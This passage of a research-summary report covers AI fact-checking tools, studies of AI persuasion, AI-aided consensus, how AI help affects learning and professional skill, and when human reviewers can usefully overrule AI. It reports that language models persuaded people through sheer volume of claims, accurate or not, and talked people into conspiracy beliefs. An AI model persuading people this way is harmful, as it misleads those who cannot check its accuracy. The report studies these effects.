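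People also use chatbots to check facts in public, for example by asking Grok, X's chatbot, about a claim during an argument. The answer appears faster because no panel of readers has to approve it first, but its accuracy then depends on the chatbot and on whether anyone checks it.

### Shared tools for tracking evidence

Community notes deal with one claim at a time. Forethought's other proposals would make it easier to judge sources and arguments in general:

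- Rhetoric highlighting would mark loaded language, unsupported claims and misused citations as people read or write.
- Reliability tracking would score public figures on whether their factual claims were true, their predictions came about and they kept their promises.
- Tests of "epistemic virtue" would rate AI systems on qualities such as precision, lack of bias and how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy.
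- Provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence.

Provenance tracing would suit Tom's claim particularly well. He might click on it and find that a newspaper took the story from a local website, which took it from an anonymous post. He could then judge how far to trust the story without the AI arguing with him. The tests of AI systems could also help, because they include "flip tests" for favouritism. A tester would ask a model to assess the same plan twice, once described as the work of the model's own maker and once as a rival's, and compare the answers.

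Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in how speakers behave. If lying reliably damaged people's reputations, they would have less reason to lie, and even someone who never used the tools would encounter fewer falsehoods. This effect depends on enough people caring about the scores. Forethought admits that most people won't seek out such tools, and suggests building them into browsers and social networks or selling them first to experts.

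Most of these tools seem technically possible, but some would be expensive. Forethought calculates that thorough rhetoric highlighting could cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and perhaps hundreds of dollars, at late-2025 prices. Errors can also accumulate in provenance tracing. If the software got each link right 95% of the time, it would trace a five-link chain correctly only 77% of the time.

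Trust is harder to gain. Unreliable public figures would have good reason to call the scores biased or set up rival ones. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. This might make the tool more acceptable, but two neighbours who chose different sources could get opposite ratings for the same councillor, leaving them without a shared standard for resolving their disagreement.

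### The same ability can spread false beliefs

An AI that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Forethought also accepts that AI could make it much harder for people to work out what to trust.

The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper first released that June. It covers four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about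 something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

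The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups in the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A persuasive model can therefore be accurate, but its persuasiveness isn't evidence of its accuracy.

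Participants were also very poor at noticing the difference. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. This is a failure of sound reliance, and it weakens the case for letting readers' approval decide which corrections appear.

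When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The original conversations were also unusual, since researchers paid people to discuss a policy and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would ignore a stranger who wanted to argue about politics. But people talk to chatbots often, and nobody has established whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

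Accurate persuasion could still do a lot of good, and much of what human campaigners tell people is misleading too. Tom would be better off talking to an accurate AI than reading a carelessly written leaflet. But if he can't tell whether an AI is accurate, his protection depends on the people who build and instruct it.

### Better reasoning or smoother wording?

A group can agree on a statement because its members understand each other, or because the wording is vague enough for everyone to accept. The Habermas Machine learned to produce statements that people endorse, so its training could have rewarded vague wording as well as mutual understanding.

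Its trials show signs of both. Participants said that their view hadn't changed in 60% of rounds, yet in two-thirds of rounds they said that the group's statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people preferred the group's wording even though they said their view hadn't changed. Good wording isn't the same as better reasoning, but it can still be valuable, since Tom may discover that the others already share his concern for his father.

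People also changed their ratings of the underlying policies, which the machine hadn't rewritten, so wording can't explain everything. Those changes could reflect good reasons or a wish to fit in with the group. To tell which, researchers could put a false claim like Tom's into one participant's opinion and see whether the group catches it. They could also ask participants to explain the other side's reasons, then check whether people on that side recognise the explanation as their own.

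Some critics reject agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas didn't want people to steer discussions towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, partly answer this in their 2026 review by saying that common ground can include a clear account of what people still disagree about. The neighbours might agree that the street needs slower traffic and that they differ on closing it. That could be more useful to the council than a vague statement in favour of safety, but a machine trained to write statements people endorse won't necessarily produce it.

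A group that reaches agreement with an AI's help may not be better at reasoning together without it. The Habermas Machine does the hardest part of a mediator's work, which is finding a position that people with different views can accept. Its users practise stating an opinion and criticising a draft, but not listening to an opponent and replying. If the group had to discuss a new problem without the AI, they might do better because they trusted each other more, or they might struggle because they had never learned how to do it themselves.

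Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tried to teach that skill directly. A student using their tool drafts a policy, such as one on the minimum wage, and an AI predicts how much each of 90 people it had interviewed would support it. The student can click on someone who objects, hear that person's reasons in recorded clips, and revise the policy. In an experiment with 44 students, some had the full tool and others saw only the predicted levels of support. Those with the full tool reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more points of view.

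Agora is meant to be a developmental aid, but the study doesn't show that it works as one. The students wrote their policies while using the tool, and the other evidence came from surveys and interviews. They were also competing for a bonus that went to the policies with the most support, which could reward learning which policies the AI predicts people will support. A test of unaided skill would have the students try to reach an agreement with real opponents some weeks later, without the tool.

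Hackenburg and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but for persuasion rather than shared reasoning. They gave 43 of the elite debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then repeated the task without the tool. They made 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

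## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI helps?

To measure unaided skill, researchers have to take the AI away, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their debaters. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' huge records of conversations can't replace such tests, because the records show what people made with the AI but not what they can now do alone.

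The evidence on whether AI keeps people from gaining skills is stronger than the evidence on whether it makes them lose skills, because learning is easier to study. A learning trial can take an afternoon, and researchers can decide at random who gets the AI. Losing a skill may take years, and it is hard to withhold a useful tool from randomly chosen doctors or accountants for that long.

### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

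*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey, covering about 15% of the maths curriculum in three year groups. In each session, pupils worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any aids. During practice, one group also had a chatbot, based on the language model GPT-4, that answered whatever they asked. Another group had a tutor built on the same model, which gave hints but withheld the answer. The rest had no AI.

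During practice, pupils with the answering chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the answering-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as them.

Pupils whose chatbot gave answers often asked it for solutions and copied them. They didn't think this had reduced their learning, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

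The exam came straight after the practice, so it couldn't show whether the gap lasted. Teachers had also helped to design the tutor, so the trial doesn't prove that hints alone made the difference. Although the tutor avoided most of the harm, its users did not do measurably better on the exam than pupils who had practised with a textbook.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), an April preprint (a paper released before peer review), describes three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, people solved fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension. People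 could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

| Test without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

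The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants than the group without AI. In the second experiment, a test before the practice removed this problem. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The reading experiment again found clear differences in both solving and skipping.

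People in the AI group scored lower partly because they skipped problems. In the second fractions experiment, they also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted, about 79% compared with 83% for people who had never had AI. People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so the lower scores are better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of a lost skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, and that people who never struggle alone don't learn what they can manage. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

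In the second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers. This group later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who were never given AI.

These results don't show that asking for hints is safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, which had no AI. An assistant they ignored is unlikely to explain that lead. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the groups' scores on the easy opening test didn't differ significantly. People who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may have differed in the same way.

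Participants also used the AI only briefly and took the test immediately afterwards, and the result had no consequences for them. People might persist longer in an exam that mattered to them.

### Learning to program

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning at work. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The engineers knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

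The engineers who had AI help averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who coded by hand. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining errors in code, which people need to supervise an AI that writes code for them.

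*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's summary of its own research, groups the AI users by how they worked. Twelve who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged below 40%, while twelve who asked it to explain concepts or the code it wrote averaged at least 65%. Two in the second group had let the AI write everything, as the heaviest delegators did, but then asked follow-up questions until they understood the result.

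Two people are too few to generalize from, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to a way of working. The whole sample was also small, and the quiz followed the task within minutes. Anthropic expects AI agents that write whole programs to affect learning more than this assistant did, but the trial didn't include them.

Barcaui's 2025 experiment, which Fan summarises, also found a loss, after a longer delay. The 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

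### When AI help improves learning

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. Fan describes an experiment in which Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. As in the other trials, participants chose how to use the assistant.

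The AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment afterwards. Kumar and colleagues (2026), also in Fan's review, had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. The participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. The researchers planned their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results.

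*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a trial in which 274 people worked on maths problems. Learning gains were 17% for people who received help written by ChatGPT and 1.85% for those who received no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help. The trial supports using AI as a cheap source of teaching material, but doesn't show that it teaches better than people do.

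How AI help is structured may also matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a system that organises learning around AI. In the short term, its users learned 0.56 standard deviations more than people with a plain assistant. The system's advantage over an AI that acted as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance, so much of the benefit might come from asking an ordinary model to teach.

The favourable results may overstate the benefits of AI. Fan cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools many others, which found a moderate average benefit from AI in maths education but also strong signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. In another review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. The benefits may also go mainly to those who already know more. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) reports that language models widened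 the gap between students with high and low prior knowledge.

Outside trials, students don't have to ask for explanations. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, in which about 47% were direct exchanges, where the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Some of those students may have already understood the material, and the conversations can't show what anyone learned.

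Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that are easy to hand to an AI. Their results on later supervised tests fell, while their unsupervised results rose. According to the education think tank FutureEd, the changes grew over nearly three years. But the researchers couldn't see whether students were using AI, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

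### Why the step matters

Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, the change that lasts after practice ends. One can improve while the other gets worse. Retrieving a fact from memory or hunting for a mistake makes practice slower and less pleasant, but the learning often lasts longer. Researchers call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". An AI that removes them can improve someone's work today while taking away the activity that builds the skill.

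One of Liu and colleagues' problems is (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A pupil has to notice that she can't subtract the fractions until they share a denominator. She rewrites 1/2 as 4/8, subtracts to get 3/8, multiplies to get 15/48 and simplifies this to 5/16. If an AI gives her 5/16, she practises none of these steps. If it only multiplies 8 by 6, she still chooses the method. If she answers 3/48 and the AI marks it wrong without showing where the mistake is, she has to find it herself.

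The best way for a pupil to divide work with an AI depends on what she is trying to learn. Leaving multiplication to the AI does little harm if she already knows her tables, but it takes away practice that a younger child needs.

This explanation fits the programming results. Engineers without AI ran into more errors, solved them on their own and did much better on the debugging questions. It also fits the empathy trial, in which people wrote all the responses and the AI only judged them. But Fan notes that researchers randomly assigned the tool, never the amount of thinking. Pupils given hints can click through them without thinking, and pupils given ready-made answers can check them line by line. The trials are consistent with the idea that skill depends on who does the mental work, but they don't prove it.

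### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

Automated systems can erode people's skills even without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used one such system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied specialists who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors were given an AI system that marked possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on their screens, but they had it only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*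 that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures.

If the fall was real, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that doctors would previously have found but now missed. But the study compared two periods, and AI may not have been the only thing that changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Staff may also have sent different patients to the rooms without AI. Researchers can adjust only for differences they recorded, such as age. A group of similar doctors who never had the AI would have helped, because changes that affected everyone would have shown up in their results too. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal to investigate, not an established effect.

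A Norwegian trial soon produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

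| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. Once it was off, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Six doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

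A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when the mix of doctors changes. The inexperienced doctors' overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because three doctors with low initial rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before, the overall rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The increase almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, so it is little evidence that the AI taught them anything.

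The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Any loss might fade once people have to work without AI again. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also had no comparison group without AI.

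If the loss does fade quickly, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use left doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. The distinction doesn't help a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a hospital would need to know the cause, because retraining might restore a lost skill, while a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may need a different working routine.

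Two other studies offer evidence against deskilling. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that doctors' detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, and that those who were already good at it kept improving. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors after their training and found better results among those who had trained with AI. But doctors improve with experience, which could hide a loss of skill in the first study, and the second included too few doctors to separate the effect of the training from differences between individuals.

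### Skills and basic capacities

A research review reported by the Czech news channel ČT24 in July 2026 distinguishes particular skills, such as solving fractions, from basic capacities that support many skills at once, such as attention and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Losing these capacities would be far more serious than losing a particular skill. The review concluded that skills decline without practice, but that it is too early to know what decades of reliance on AI would do to basic capacities, or how it would affect children at critical stages of development.

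Satellite navigation has been around for longer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study linking it to worse spatial memory, which Landes and colleagues also cite, found the same pattern in a follow-up three years later. The study can't fully rule out another explanation, that people with a poor sense of direction use navigation more. Research on London taxi drivers found that years of finding their own way enlarged a part of the brain involved in spatial memory. Practice can apparently build such a capacity, but this doesn't prove that it shrinks when people stop practising.

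In a small preprint study by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025), participants who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of their essays. They also did worse than others when they later wrote without it. People often cite the study as evidence that ChatGPT harms the brain, but neither the connectivity result nor the recall result shows lasting damage to memory. Weaker connectivity is unsurprising in someone doing less of the writing, and people naturally remember less of a text they didn't compose. The later writing result is more relevant to unaided skill, but people who had written their earlier essays alone had also had more practice.

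### Hints, fading help and practice without AI

Giving hints before answers has the most direct support of the proposed remedies, because the Turkish trial compared hints with answers. But beginners who don't know what to do with a hint probably won't learn much from it. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) found that students were much more likely to revise their work when the AI told them what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. A mixture of the two worked best, though more revision doesn't necessarily mean that students learned to write better.

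Learners can also avoid the hints. Chatbot makers offer learning modes that explain instead of just answering, but a pupil with homework due in an hour can switch the mode off or open another chatbot. Liu and colleagues call such features "band-aids" for this reason and want developers to train AI to support people's long-term abilities. Schools have more control over how pupils use chatbots in supervised lessons than chatbot makers have over how they use them for homework.

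An AI could gradually reduce its help as a learner improves. It could first show a pupil how to solve a whole fraction problem. Next time it would leave the last step to her, then the last two, and eventually all of them. Good mentors adjust their help in a similar way, but none of the trials described here tested an AI that gradually withdrew its help.

The AI would also need to withdraw its help at the right time. If it assessed a pupil by work she did with that help, it could badly overestimate her ability. The Turkish pupils who used the tutor did 127% better in practice sessions but no better in the exam. A tutor that gradually withdraws its help would therefore have to regularly set problems for the pupil to solve alone, and base its decisions on the results.

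Regular unaided practice is also the usual remedy for lost skill. Pilots faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Bastani and colleagues mention that over-reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to handle the controls and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots who only practise steering by hand may therefore neglect the mental skills they are most likely to lose.

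The doctors in the Polish study already worked without AI on some days, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback, for instance from a colleague who reviews recordings and points out what they missed, but that is a guess. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

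### Which skills are worth keeping?

Practice takes time, so nobody can keep every skill that a machine could replace. Whether a skill is worth practising depends partly on how quickly someone might need it. People relearn things faster than they first learned them, so an accountant whose software fails can spend a day relearning from the manual. A pilot has no time to relearn when the autopilot fails, and Margondai and colleagues argue that the delay itself is dangerous in such jobs.

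Other skills matter because people need them to check the AI or to learn something harder. An engineer who can't debug has no good way to tell whether the AI's code works, though one who forgets a command can look it up. A pupil who leaves fractions to a machine and never understands them will struggle with algebra. Some skills may also be valuable in themselves, as Vallor argues about moral judgement.

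For a skill like finding adenomas, any loss should be weighed against the AI's benefit. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1% when it was on. Suppose a hospital gained those 8.8 percentage points whenever the AI was on and lost the Polish study's 6 points whenever it was off. It would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the AI in more than about 41% of colonoscopies. If its experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, as in Norway, any loss of skill would make the hospital worse off.

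Even in the favourable case, patients examined without AI would be worse off, while the benefit went to others. Many of the extra adenomas that AI finds are small, and the trials didn't measure whether finding them prevents cancer. A hospital that could guarantee the AI for every patient would have less reason to preserve the unaided skill, although its doctors would still need enough of it to notice when the system was missing things.

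## Can people tell when to overrule AI advice?

Organisations that hand a task to a machine usually keep a person to catch its mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why that job is so hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, including emergencies. Operators need more skill than usual in an emergency, because something has already gone wrong, but their skill has faded after months of watching the machine do the work. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have had that practice.

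People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm could detect the faults, but then somebody would have to notice when the alarm failed. Making operators write down the readings wouldn't keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

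Bainbridge considered it a more serious irony that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Some answers are easier to check than to produce, so people can sometimes judge AI advice they couldn't have come up with themselves. A programmer can run code she couldn't have written and see whether it works. But Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and language models often don't, since they can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact.

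### Following wrong advice

Automation bias has persisted with newer AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An interface that accepts a suggestion with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it may therefore lead people to accept suggestions without thinking about them.

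Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms and said they came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. A better AI can also make people less careful. Dell'Acqua found in 2022 that recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

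Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops reasoning and adopts the machine's answer as her own. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

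In the first experiment, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without a chatbot (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

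The figure of 79.8% exaggerates how much reasoning people gave up. Many of them would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large given that nobody had to use the chatbot.

Most evidence from ordinary work is self-reported. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. But people may trust AI most with routine tasks that need little critical thinking, and the survey couldn't show whether anyone had accepted a wrong answer.

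People also reject correct advice. Shaw and Nave's participants overruled 7.3% of the chatbot's correct answers. With an accurate AI, rejecting correct answers can do more damage than accepting wrong ones, even though it may seem minor by comparison.

### How often a checker can afford to be wrong

Suppose Priya works in a public benefits office, where an AI assesses disability claims and she can overrule it. Suppose also that each claim has one right answer under the rules. The AI is right with probability *a*. Priya corrects its errors with probability *d*, and she spoils its right answers with probability *f*. Together they are right with probability

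*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The first part covers the right answers that Priya leaves alone, and the second covers the errors she corrects. She improves on the AI only if she corrects more wrong answers than she makes right answers wrong, which requires *f* to be below (1 − *a*)*d*/*a*.

The table shows what this means for 1,000 claims if Priya corrects half of the AI's errors.

| AI accuracy | AI errors | Errors Priya corrects | Right answers she can spoil before she does net harm |
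|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

Priya may be just as good at her job in the last row as in the first, but there are fewer errors for her to correct and more right answers for her to spoil. She would probably also find it harder to correct half of the errors, because her attention would wander when errors were rare and the remaining ones might be subtler. If she corrected only 20% of the errors of an AI that was 99% accurate, she could spoil no more than one right answer in 495 without lowering overall accuracy.

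The office can use the same condition to test Priya's decisions to overrule the AI. She affects accuracy only when she overrules it, so experts can review those claims and count whether she corrected more answers than she made wrong. That review wouldn't show how many of the AI's errors she missed.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea of real rates. People overruled 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. The second figure is an upper limit for *d*, because some people who rejected a wrong answer gave another wrong answer. At those rates, people would improve on an AI only if it was right less than about 73% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, their overruling would lower accuracy to 89% at best.

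This calculation assumes that people would treat a much better AI the way they treated a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They might overrule it less, which would spoil fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors. People would still benefit greatly from the AI despite making its answers worse, because 89% is far better than the 45.8% they managed without the chatbot.

### What human and AI teams achieve

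*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many tasks, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

When people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

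Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference, because the AI was 73% accurate at both. People scored 81% alone at classifying pictures of birds and 90% with the AI. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. People scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI. If they corrected half of the AI's errors, they must have changed about 24% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion, which would mean that the people who most need an AI's help are the worst at supervising it.

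Most of these experiments used older AI systems that made predictions or classified things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

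AI agents searched for the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers for this update. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, so errors may remain. The studies also had to go through peer review, so many of them probably tested models well behind today's. Still, the new analysis shares almost no studies with the old one, and the shortfall persists with more capable AI.

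Neither analysis implies that people should always leave the work to AI. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from tasks in which people chose between set options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain may have been due to chance. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

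### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation helps people tell when to overrule an AI only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study explained its wrong answers too, and people mostly followed them.

The pooled evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their newer analysis, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI explained itself. This may not mean that they got better at spotting the AI's errors, since the explanatory display in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raised people's scores only by making them agree with the AI more often. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without.

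Explanations would probably help Priya more if she could check them quickly. "The claimant doesn't qualify because of insufficient evidence" gives her nothing specific to check, but if the explanation is that the file has no letter from a specialist, she can open the file and look for one.

An AI's stated confidence may be more useful for deciding which claims a reviewer sees than for persuading her about each one. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are right. It marks 100 as uncertain, and is right about 70 of those and 880 of the other 900. The reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees, but makes 5% of the right answers wrong. If she reviews everything, she corrects 25 errors and introduces about 48. If she reviews only the uncertain claims, she corrects 15 and introduces three or four.

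This arrangement works only if the AI is less accurate when it reports being uncertain. It also lets 20 errors through unreviewed, and some could be serious. And it recreates Bainbridge's first irony, since Priya gets only the hard claims and no longer sees the ordinary ones from which she learned what a normal claim looks like.

### Answering first

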